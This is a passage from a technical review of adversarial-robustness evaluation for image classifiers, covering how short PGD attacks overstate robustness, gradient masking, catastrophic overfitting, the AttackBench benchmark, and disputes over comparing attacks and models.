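On many defended models, accuracy falls steeply at first and then almost stops falling as the attack runs for more iterations. On Doldo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it fell from 83.5% to 71.6% or lower within three iterations and ended at 59.6% after up to 1,000. The images that the attack broke took 3.18 iterations on average, so at most 260 of the 10,000 images can have failed after iteration 20, and at most 52 after iteration 100.

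A slow decline in accuracy is easy to overlook on other models. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images are still classified correctly after the early fall, and each further iteration breaks 0.05% of the remaining ones. Ten more iterations would lower accuracy by about 0.25 points, which looks flat on a graph, but 1,000 would lower it by almost 20 points if the rate stayed the same.

### From a flat curve to a near-exact estimate

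A flat curve is a common reason for trusting a short attack. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for example, judged 20 iterations sufficient because the loss had levelled off before the end of the run. To conclude that the measured accuracy is close to the true worst case, an evaluator needs four premises:

1. The curve is flat over the last iterations of the run.
2. It would stay flat if the run continued.
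3. Runs with other starting points or settings would end at about the same accuracy.
4. Gradient attacks can find most of the errors that exist within the radius.

A plot of accuracy against iterations can show whether accuracy has stopped falling, but not whether the attack has found the worst case. Even the evidence that accuracy has stopped falling depends on the number of images tested. If none of 1,000 random images fails in the last ten iterations, the share of all images that would fail in those iterations is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't cover later iterations.

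The second premise often fails when the run is very short. The diversity-trained ensemble from the comparisons of step sizes and losses was originally evaluated with ten steps of PGD. Pintor and colleagues measured its accuracy as 48% under that attack and 0% with 100 steps.

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD runs from many random starts reach similarly high losses, so one run should be nearly as good as another. The ImageNet results in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) fit this view. Going from one restart to ten lowered one adversarially trained model's accuracy from 43.46% to 43.43%, and another's, at a larger radius, from 30.28% to 30.18%. But all those runs used the same step size and loss function. Croce and Hein found that fixed-step PGD tended to level off at a lower loss than APGD, whichever step size they chose.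 They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

The fourth premise can be checked directly only on small networks. Wong and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST and used an integer-programming solver to compute their exact worst-case accuracy at a radius of 0.1, which was 96.7% for one and 96.8% for the other. PGD with 50 iterations and ten restarts reduced accuracy to 97.66% and 97.53% respectively, within one percentage point of the exact figures. However, the networks were trained for a radius of 0.3, where PGD reduced accuracy to 89.90% and 88.77% and the solver could not finish in a reasonable time. PGD's error grew with the radius in the first section's exact comparison, so the close agreement at 0.1 may not extend to 0.3.

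### Why a run stalls

Accuracy may stop falling because the attack has found adversarial examples for nearly every input that has one, as apparently happened on the two MNIST networks. The attack may also have stalled because of a bad step size, a vanished gradient or a cycle between points already tried, and the accuracy curve can look equally flat in all of these cases.

A defence called Turning a Weakness into a Strength illustrates the step-size problem. It combines several detectors of adversarial inputs, and Pintor and colleagues tested one of them. The original evaluation ran PGD for 50 iterations with the raw gradient instead of a rescaled one. The gradients were very small, so the attack made little progress, and the model kept 77% accuracy. Using ordinary PGD steps and 100 iterations reduced accuracy to 1%.

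Defensive distillation trains a network so that its softmax saturates, which leaves almost no cross-entropy gradient for an attack to follow, as with the rescaled logits discussed earlier. The original attack left 95% accuracy and APGD with cross-entropy left 99%, so adapting the step size didn't help. Switching APGD to the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 0%.

Both the distilled network and the rescaled logits are cases of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial inputs exist. Masking can also occur without vanishing gradients, because on a jagged loss surface the gradient may be large but accurate only within a tiny distance. To attack the k-Winners-Take-All defense, Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. Together with other fixes to the attack, this reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%.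 Each step takes about 4,000 passes, so an evaluator with a small budget may be able to detect this type of masking but not overcome it.

Other defences contain a component that has no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression of the input. One such defence was originally evaluated by attacking the network without the compression and then testing the resulting images on the full defence. In Pintor and colleagues' version of this test, accuracy was 74%. It fell to 1% when they used an approximate gradient for the compression and an attack that aimed for confident errors. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that many language model defences that had looked strong in their original evaluations also failed against stronger attacks adapted to them.

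A cycle is the easiest stall to recognise because the attack returns to an image it has already produced, as described earlier. Escaping the cycle requires a new start or a different step size.

### Logit pairing

In 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which trains a network to give similar scores to an image and to an attacked version of it. The training loss is

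$$L(x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(z(x),\, z(x + \delta)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two sets of scores and $\lambda$ is the weight of this penalty. They reported that an ImageNet classifier trained this way kept 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks at a radius of 16/255. They gave 1.5% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training in the same setting.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) started with the developers' evaluation code, whose PGD attack took 20 steps by default. Raising this to 100 greatly reduced the measured accuracy. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6% under targeted attacks, which produced the chosen wrong class in 98.6% of cases, and to 0.1% under untargeted attacks.

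They also tracked the loss during individual attacks. PGD needed more steps to succeed on the ALP network than on an ordinarily trained one, but at 16/255 both networks ended with roughly 0% accuracy. Plots showed that ALP sometimes made the loss surface around an image lower and bumpier. ALP had slowed the attack, so a 20-step evaluation overstated the network's robustness.

The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different models. The developers of ALP accepted the result of Engstrom and colleagues but said that their own published figures came from models they had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, avoided this problem by running short and long attacks on the same models. These included a released ALP model for Tiny ImageNet and models they trained themselves using two methods from the same proposal that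 need less computation. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of unattacked images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores.

The short attack in the table takes 40 steps of ε/30 on MNIST and 10 steps of ε/8 on the other datasets. The long attack takes 200 steps of about 0.65ε on MNIST and 400 steps of ε/4 on the other datasets. "Many starts" means 10,000 starts on MNIST and 100 on the others. All figures are robust accuracies on 1,000 images.

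| Dataset and training | Short PGD, one start | Long PGD, one start | Long PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released ALP model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
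| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

The released ALP model lost almost nine tenths of its apparent robustness, and the adversarially trained Tiny ImageNet model lost about a third. Mosbach and colleagues changed the step size and the number of steps together, so the table doesn't show which mattered more. The short attacks could move at most 1.33ε on MNIST and 1.25ε on the other datasets. That is not always enough to get from a random start to the far side of the allowed range, which probably explains some of their weakness.

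The last column also shows that one long run is sometimes not enough. On the MNIST model with logit squeezing, 200 steps from one start left 39.0% accuracy, and 10,000 starts removed nearly all of it. For the model with clean logit pairing, Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on individual images. On some images, only a few runs ended with a loss above $-\ln(0.1)$, or 2.30. With ten classes, a loss above this value guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class has a higher one.

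If one start in 1,000 succeeds on an image, 20 starts have a 2% chance of finding the error, while 10,000 starts would almost certainly find it. But 10,000 runs of 200 steps take four million passes per surviving image, far beyond any small budget. On MNIST, comparing the short attack with a single long run gave a warning with less computation. The long run lowered the logit-squeezing model's accuracy by 32 points and the adversarially trained model's by only 2.5. The same comparison was less clear on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained model also lost half of its measured accuracy.

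Logit pairing did sometimes improve accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with ALP but without additional adversarial training kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best model from adversarial training alone. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gain was real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss surface.

### Catastrophic overfitting

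Logit pairing made multi-step attacks slower, but training on FGSM can leave a network with no robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting because accuracy under PGD drops suddenly to 0% during training, even on the training images.

In one experiment, researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples at a radius of 8/255, varying only the training attack's starting point and step size. They then attacked each network with 50 iterations of PGD and ten restarts.

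| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two networks that collapsed were among the three most accurate on clean images, so clean accuracy did not reveal the problem. Wong and colleagues suspect that the attacks used to train these two were too uniform. FGSM from the original image moves each pixel by the full radius or not at all, and a step of 16/255 from a random start pushes every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of the allowed range. The network then never trains on the points in between, where PGD can find errors.

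With a random start, the collapse can still happen at some radii. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) compares several training methods on CIFAR-10, using three random seeds for each. The table gives the averages over those seeds at a radius of 12/255. N-FGSM is one-step training with starting noise twice as wide as the radius, and GradAlign is a method by Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020).

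| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 iterations and ten restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 66.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 71.30% | 36.23% | 30.32% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 74.17% | 34.87% | 30.05% |
| PGD-2 | 78.97% | 32.99% | 28.63% |

In a second set of runs in the same thesis, the first two methods have nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack as before, at 0.00% and 30.25%. Both methods train with a single gradient step per image, so the number of attack steps in training doesn't by itself determine whether a network collapses. Chance can also affect the outcome. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, networks trained using FGSM from a random start averaged 10.58% accuracy under PGD with a standard deviation of 13.10 points, which suggests that training collapsed for only some seeds.

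On the networks in the table that did not collapse, AutoAttack lowered accuracy four to six points further than PGD, even though PGD used up to 1,000 passes per image. Part of this gap probably comes from AutoAttack's use of other losses and targets. Hundreds of iterations of one kind of attack did not bring accuracy close to the worst case at this radius, so a plateau in accuracy does not show that an attack has found the worst case.

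Lin traces the collapse mainly to the network's early layers. Lin reports that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had observed that affected networks become highly distorted, and that they proposed GradAlign to smooth the loss surface around each image. FGSM can fail on a sharply curved loss surface even when there are errors nearby. When Lin deleted the largest 10% of weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network, its accuracy fell by 22 points under FGSM but rose from almost nothing to 2.65% under PGD. Lin interprets the deleted weights as part of a shortcut that defeats one-step attacks without making the network robust.

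Detecting the collapse takes very little computation. In one of Lin's training runs, a single seven-step PGD run per image, or 14 passes, was enough to show accuracy dropping to nearly zero in the ninth epoch. Wong and colleagues run PGD on one small batch of training images and stop training when accuracy on the attacked batch collapses. This partly rescued the two failed networks in their table, which reached 38.86% and 40.38% accuracy under PGD.

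A one-step attack that lowers the loss is another sign, and it takes even less compute to check. Lin calls the resulting images abnormal adversarial examples and found that their number rises sharply when a network collapses. Counting them takes one extra forward pass per image after the FGSM step.

### Average loss curves

Survival curves can mislead, so an evaluator might look at the loss instead, which changes at every step even when no image fails. Durgule tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. All the models had the same small architecture with two convolutional layers. One was trained on clean images, and two were trained partly on PGD-20 examples, one with a radius of 0.1 and the other with 0.2.

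| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 0.1 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD-20, radius 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD-20, radius 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

These accuracies come from PGD-20 with three restarts on all 10,000 test images. For the loss curves, Durgule recorded one PGD-20 run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model, at a radius of 0.1. The average losses of the two adversarially trained models followed almost the same path and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this small difference with the 60-point gap in robust accuracy and concludes that average loss doesn't reliably distinguish strong models from weak ones.

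The comparison mixes two radii. The loss curves are from radius 0.1, where the models' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, but the 60-point gap is at radius 0.2. Two models that are about equally robust at 0.1 would be expected to have similar loss curves there. The experiment does show that a loss curve at one radius is a poor guide to robustness at another. To test the broader claim, Durgule would need to compare the loss curves at 0.2 and go beyond one small network and one dataset.

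The same objection applies to the claim that steps to failure clearly separate the two models, because that comparison also uses radius 0.1. Robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy is roughly the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack, which is 85% for one model and 89% for the other. The two survival curves must therefore end close together, although the remaining images could fail faster on one model than on the other.

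A simpler reason not to rely on average loss is that two models with the same average can differ in robust accuracy. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.45 on each of ten attacked images. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.64 every time, so its robust accuracy is 100%. A second model has a loss of 0.1 on nine images and 3.6 on the tenth, which it misclassifies. Its average loss is also 0.45, but its robust accuracy is 90%.

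Durgule also measured how well successive gradients agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the model trained at radius 0.1 and 0.198 for the model trained at 0.2, even though the second model is far more robust at the larger radius. Stable gradients make an attack easier to run, but they don't show that the model is robust to it.

### Checks that fit a small budget

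Running PGD-20 on 10,000 images takes up to 400,000 passes. Running all the checks below would add about a quarter of that. "Survivors" are images chosen at random from those PGD-20 failed to break, and the pass counts exclude final checks.

| Check | Images | Passes | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros in the first gradient | 10 | 20 | All or nearly all entries are zero |
| Loss at 100 points very close to the image | 10 | 1,010 | Loss changes by 10% or more on average |
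| PGD-20 at a radius of 0.5 | 100 | 4,000 | Accuracy stays well above chance |
| PGD-20 with the margin loss | 100 survivors | 4,000 | Several survivors break |
| PGD-200 from a new random start | 100 survivors | 40,000 | Several survivors break |
| Square Attack, 500 queries | 100 survivors | 50,000 | Several survivors break |

The longer attack can also be used to roughly correct the measured accuracy. If it breaks 20 of the 100 survivors, the short attack probably missed errors on about 20% of all survivors, with a standard error of four points. A measured accuracy of 50% would then fall to about 40%, give or take two points. This calculation requires the 100 to be a random sample of all survivors. Attacking those with the highest margin loss would find errors sooner, but their error rate would not represent the rest.

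Testing at a larger radius can show that an attack is missing errors, because the upper limit on robust accuracy is known in advance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model must give all these grey images the same label, so its true robust accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set is at most 10%. If accuracy under PGD is still 60%, PGD has missed many errors.

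No single alternative loss is sufficient for every defense. The DLR loss immediately showed that defensive distillation was not robust, but it reduced the accuracy of the detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* only to 68%, while cross-entropy reduced it to 3%.

Gradient-free attacks can reveal that a model's robustness was overestimated but still miss the worst case. Mosbach and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the loss at random nearby points. On the MNIST model with logit squeezing, it left 54.1% accuracy, which was 16.5 points below the short PGD attack but 49 points above the strongest attack. If each of its 8,192 samples per iteration needed one forward pass, SPSA used about 1.6 million passes per image. For a small budget, it is more realistic to run Square Attack on a few of the images that earlier attacks failed to fool.

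The first two checks in the table come from Pintor and colleagues, who define six indicators of attack failure, each linked to a likely repair. Two others need only the log of an attack that has already run. One flags images that the model misclassified during the run but not at the end. The other flags runs that had not converged. It tracks the best loss found so far, $\hat{L}$, which falls as the attack improves in their notation, and computes how much of the total improvement came in the last $k$ of $n$ iterations:

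$$D = \frac{|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-k)}|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}.$$

If $D$ is 1% or more, the attack was still improving and needs more steps or a different step size. Pintor and colleagues set $k$ to 10, which does not work for very short attacks. In a ten-step run, the last ten iterations are the whole run, so $D$ equals 1 whenever the attack has made any progress. A PGD-10 evaluation would need a window of two or three steps.

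A low $D$ doesn't prove that the attack succeeded either, because a stalled attack has also stopped improving. The convergence indicator did not flag the original evaluation of defensive distillation, in which the attack left accuracy at 95%. The indicator for unavailable gradients did flag it, as did the sixth indicator, which checks whether the attack can succeed with no limit on the radius. The fifth indicator applies to transferred attacks and flags images that fool the substitute model but not the real one.

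The unlimited attack can also raise doubts about evaluations that are probably sound. Pintor and colleagues ran it on ten images for each of six recently published defences, using two forms of APGD. It failed on all ten images for one defence and on two to five for the others, and they judged all six evaluations unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong for accuracy at 8/255. One of the six appears to be the AWP model on which AutoAttack and A3, two rather different attacks, agreed to within 0.1 points. An unlimited attack can get stuck far outside the radius, which has no bearing on the errors inside it. Failure on all ten images is a much stronger warning than failure on three.

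## Comparing attacks and models at equal cost

Papers that use short attacks usually claim either that one attack is stronger than another or that one model is more robust than another. Both claims are based on accuracy after an attack, but a small compute budget affects them differently.

### Curves that cross

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. In the first case below, the attack can break 38 of them, and each step breaks half of those that remain. In the second case, it can break 45, but each step breaks only 10% of those that remain.

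| Steps | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast curve | 90.0% | 71.0% | 53.2% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Slow curve | 90.0% | 85.5% | 71.6% | 60.7% | 50.5% | 45.0% |

The curves cross between steps 17 and 18. If they show two attacks on the same model, the fast attack is ahead by 18 points at five steps and the slow one is ahead by seven at 100, so an evaluator should choose between them based on how many steps are available.

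If the curves show the same attack on two models, the model with the slow curve looks 18 points more robust after five steps and seven points less robust after 100. At most one of these rankings can be right, because a model's worst-case accuracy doesn't depend on how many steps the evaluator took. Even the 100-step ranking could be wrong, because it only shows that worst-case accuracy is at most 45% for the model with the slow curve and at most 52% for the other, whose true value could still be lower.

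Real models can switch rank when the attack gets longer. On CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues' model with logit squeezing was 11 points ahead of their adversarially trained model under the short attack but five points behind it under the longest.

Proving that one model is more robust than another requires a lower bound on its robust accuracy that exceeds an upper bound on the other's. The MNIST model from the first section has a verified accuracy of at least 93.32% at radius 0.3. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the other eight MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested at that radius to 92.83% or less, so the verified model is certainly more robust than all of them on this test set. Most larger networks have no useful lower bound, so ranking them requires assuming that the attacks missed a similar share of errors on each model.

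### How AttackBench scores an attack

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench, a benchmark that limits the number of passes each attack can make. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code, on five CIFAR-10 models. They also ran 35 implementations on four ImageNet models.

The benchmark wraps each model in code that counts the forward and backward passes used on each image. After 2,000 passes on an image, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but can't make further progress. The wrapper also records the smallest successful change found during the run, in case the attack returns a worse one.

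The score uses the curve of robust accuracy against radius. A stronger attack finds smaller changes, so accuracy falls at smaller radii and the area under the curve is smaller. Let $A$ be this area for one attack and $A^*$ the area when each image gets the best result from any attack in the benchmark. If $\rho$ is the model's clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ is the radius at which the best curve reaches zero, the attack's local optimality is

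$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

An attack that finds nothing within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0, and one that matches the best known result on every image scores 1.

For example, one attack in the section on alternatives to PGD found changes of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 14 (in units of 1/255) for five images. If the best known changes are 3, 4, 6, 9 and 12, the best curve reaches zero at 12. The model classified all five original images correctly, so each area is the average change, with changes above 12 counted as 12. This gives $A = 36/5 = 7.2$ and $A^* = 34/5 = 6.8$, so the local optimality is $(12 - 7.2)/(12 - 6.8) = 0.92$.

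A score of 92% doesn't indicate how well the attack performs at any one radius. In the example, the attack matches the best known result at radius 8, where both leave 40% accuracy, but at radius 4 the attack leaves 80% and the best known result leaves 60%.

Global optimality is the average of an attack's local scores over all the models for a dataset. A high score means that the attack came close to the best results found by any of the tested attacks, which may still be far from the true minimum.

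### The ranking at 2,000 passes

The table shows the attack with the highest global optimality for each norm. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed input values, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

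Some attacks lead by very small margins. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, untargeted APGD scored 97.5%, behind the targeted version. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time instead of 128, the untargeted version moved ahead, 98.5% to 97.7%.

The averages also depend heavily on which models the benchmark includes. The next table gives ℓ∞ scores for an undefended CIFAR-10 model, an adversarially trained one, and k-Winners-Take-All, the defence with a jagged loss surface. The last column also includes two models not shown, and its FMN and FAB figures are averages of the published per-model scores.

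| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | k-Winners-Take-All | All five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | 99.5% | 99.8% | 94.7% | 97.6% |
| APGD | 99.0% | 98.4% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| PGD (AdvLib library) | 96.9% | 95.9% | 81.9% | 93.2% |
| FMN | 97.0% | 98.7% | 81.1% | 90.4% |
| FAB (AdvLib library) | 97.7% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 78.3% |

Without k-Winners-Take-All, FAB would average 97.8% and beat this version of PGD. FMN ranks below PGD overall, but on the adversarially trained model it did better than PGD and slightly better than untargeted APGD. An evaluator with an ordinary robust model would learn more from the results on the adversarially trained model than from the overall ranking.

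These results don't show which attack performs best at 20 iterations, because the cap of 2,000 passes allows about 1,000 PGD iterations, 50 times as many as PGD-20. PGD and APGD work at a fixed radius, so the benchmark runs them at ten radii per image, with about 100 iterations at each. In ℓ∞, the radius search starts at 1/255 and doubles the radius after the attack fails or halves it after the attack succeeds. Once it has found one radius where the attack succeeds and one where it fails, it runs a binary search between them.

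With a cap of 40 passes, the same procedure would allow PGD two iterations at each radius and FMN 20 in a single run. That would favour FMN for measuring the whole curve, but an evaluator interested only in 8/255 could run PGD for all 20 iterations at that radius.

The benchmark also kept each implementation's default settings, apart from changes needed to fit the cap. Defaults suited to hundreds of iterations may work badly with only 20. They can also weaken an attack in long runs, since tuning made FMN competitive with APGD in Mura and colleagues' tests.

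The paper's appendix reports the same 2,000-pass cap throughout, and the project page by Cinà, Rony and Pintor also describes a single maximum. Some attacks stop well before the cap, so their per-model results give some indication of performance at smaller budgets. On the adversarially trained model, one version of a trust-region attack by Yao and colleagues averaged 65 passes per image and scored 91.4%. A trust-region method adjusts its step size according to how well a simple local approximation predicted the last step. FGSM, tried at a range of radii, used 60 passes and scored 60.3%.

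The PGD variants scored 94.6% to 97.9% on that model, but used about 2,000 passes each. The trust-region attack therefore looks like a good candidate for measuring a whole curve with few passes, although there are no PGD or FMN results at 65 passes to compare it with. It did less well on k-Winners-Take-All, where it scored at most 64% even with around 300 passes.

### One attack in several libraries

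Comparing two attacks also means comparing their implementations. The table shows the ℓ∞ local optimality of PGD from five libraries on two of the CIFAR-10 models. All five used about 2,000 passes per image.

| Library | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| Foolbox | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| TorchAttacks | 88.6% | 97.8% |
| DeepRobust | 86.0% | 97.9% |
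| ART | 77.4% | 96.8% |

The two libraries whose PGD performs best on the undefended model perform worst on the robust one. This would happen if their default step shrinks with the radius while the other three libraries use a fixed step. On an undefended model, the search has to test very small radii, where a fixed step could be far too large. APGD's lead over PGD on the robust model is either 0.5 or 3.8 points, depending on which library supplies PGD.

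APGD varies even more between implementations. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of starts, which defaults to five in ART and one in the original. ART's version uses so many passes at each radius that it reaches the cap on passes before trying the smaller radii. At a single radius, it could be just as strong as the original.

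On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 97% in ℓ∞, while the original version scored 39.1%. The paper notes that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and that the original ran with cross-entropy. This difference in loss can't easily explain the 58-point gap, because iterated FGSM, which normally maximises cross-entropy, scored 98% on the same models.

Running time also depends on the library. On the undefended model, PGD took 727 seconds in Foolbox and 261 in AdvLib, with the same pass counts. AdvLib is the only library that lets each image in a batch have its own radius, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

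The lowest scores in the benchmark may be unreliable. TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass per image and succeeded on none, so by definition its local optimality should be 0, but the per-model ℓ∞ tables list it as 56% to 66%. The scores of other attacks that failed on some images, including FGSM, may therefore also be too high.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues advise practitioners to audit an implementation before using it to evaluate a model. One simple audit is to reproduce a published result.

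### The dispute over PGD and APGD

APGD beat every fixed-step version of PGD on most models in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison. In 2025, Doldo and colleagues compared the two attacks on seven CIFAR models and concluded that PGD alone is often stronger. Both attacks maximised cross-entropy at a radius of ε = 8/255. PGD made one run of up to 500 iterations with a step of ε/4. APGD's published totals work out to 500 iterations per image that survived the attack, presumably from five runs of 100.

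| Model | APGD | PGD | APGD minus PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (EDM version) | 56.48% | 45.02% | +11.46 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (TRADES version) | 51.01% | 40.30% | +10.71 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 48.41% | 48.19% | +0.22 |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.46% | 38.93% | −0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 70.09% | 59.05% | +11.04 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 69.35% | 62.02% | +7.33 |
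| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 58.38% | 59.61% | −1.23 |

APGD was weaker than PGD on five of the seven models. On four of them the gap was 7 to 11 points, far larger than the usual difference between step rules on adversarially trained models. The architecture doesn't explain the gap, since APGD did slightly better than PGD on one XCiT-L12 and 11 points worse on the other.

Croce and Hein attacked the same public model by Carmon and colleagues at the same radius, so the results can be checked directly. The model's clean accuracy is 89.69% in both papers.

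| Attack on Carmon and colleagues' network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| APGD, 2025 comparison | 69.35% |
| PGD, 2025 comparison | 62.02% |
| APGD, five runs of 100 iterations, 2020 | 61.47% |
| APGD, one run of 100 iterations, 2020 | 61.74% |
| PGD, step ε/4, five runs of 100 iterations, 2020 | 61.86% |
| Square Attack, 2020 | 66.63% |
| AutoAttack, 2020 | 59.53% |

The two PGD results agree to within 0.2 points, but the APGD results differ by almost eight points. Random starts can't explain that difference, because a single APGD run in 2020 came within 0.3 points of the result from five runs. If the 2025 figure were right, APGD would be weaker than the gradient-free Square Attack. Accuracy under APGD would also be nearly ten points higher than under AutoAttack, although cross-entropy APGD is AutoAttack's first component. By contrast, Doldo and colleagues say their PGD results on CIFAR-10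 are all within three points of the RobustBench leaderboard, and the 2.5-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack here is consistent with that.

The evidence therefore favours the 2020 result for this model, in which APGD is stronger than PGD by about 0.4 points. Something probably went wrong in the 2025 APGD run, even though it used AutoAttack's implementation unchanged. The same problem may explain the other three large gaps, though this is less certain for the two adaptive-smoothing models, on which PGD also behaved unusually by rarely repeating a point within 1,000 iterations.

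Doldo and colleagues also argue that the 2020 comparison put PGD at a disadvantage, because PGD could have restarted from a new point whenever it began to cycle. The objection is fair, but on Carmon and colleagues' network these extra starts lowered accuracy by only 0.10 points, a quarter of APGD's lead in that comparison.

The argument about cost is better supported. On the ResNet-18, PGD with cycle detection used about 208,000 iterations on surviving images and APGD used 2.9 million, and their results differed by 1.2 points. An evaluator could reasonably run PGD first and use APGD only on the images that survive. These results don't show which attack is stronger at 10 or 20 iterations, because every run was allowed at least 100.

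### Targeted transfer attacks

Short runs apparently misled a line of research on targeted transfer attacks. In these attacks, the transferred image must make the target model predict one chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error at all.

According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Zhao and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer because they stopped their attacks after a few iterations. Iterated FGSM combined with simple transfer techniques looked poor after 10 or 20 iterations but reached high success rates with enough iterations. Using the target class's score, $z_t$, as the loss made this attack competitive with much more elaborate state-of-the-art attacks.

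The choice of loss probably matters more in long runs because the targeted cross-entropy gradient fades as the surrogate becomes confident in the target class. As *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) notes, the score loss can grow without limit. Later steps therefore still strengthen the target class, which may help the image fool a model the attacker hasn't used.

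Later results confirm that the number of iterations strongly affects the success rate. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tested the score loss on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. For one pair of models, the attack succeeded on 31.4% of images after 20 iterations, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. Across this and five other pairs, the success rate after 20 iterations was 28% to 44% of the rate after 300, and the rate after 100 was 79% to 89% of it.

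These figures are for one attack, so they show how easily two attacks could swap ranks as iterations increase but don't confirm that it happens. Compared with the first pair of figures, a rival that succeeded on 40% of images after 20 iterations and 60% after 300 would be well ahead at 20 iterations but well behind by 300.

Here, too, attacks use different amounts of computation for the same number of iterations. The self-universality attack makes two forward passes per iteration, one for the whole image and one for a local part of it, while three competing methods make at least five. Over 300 iterations, that is 600 forward passes compared with 1,500 or more.

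### Ranking models with one attack

A model ranking can go wrong even when every model faces the same long attack. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be two models' measured accuracies, and suppose the attack overstates each by somewhere between 0 and $B$ points. The first model's true accuracy is at least $m_1 - B$, and the second's is at most $m_2$. The first is therefore certainly more robust only if

$$m_1 - m_2 > B.$$

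Doldo and colleagues provide rough values for $B$, at least relative to AutoAttack. They compared 1,000-step PGD with RobustBench on 12 models. The gap was at most one point on four of the five ImageNet models, at most three points on CIFAR-10 and at most seven on CIFAR-100. The table applies these limits to the CIFAR results.

| Model | PGD, 1,000 steps | Possible AutoAttack result |
|---|---|---|
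| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 62.01% | 59.0–62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 59.61% | 56.6–59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 56.1–59.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 48.19% | 41.2–48.2% |
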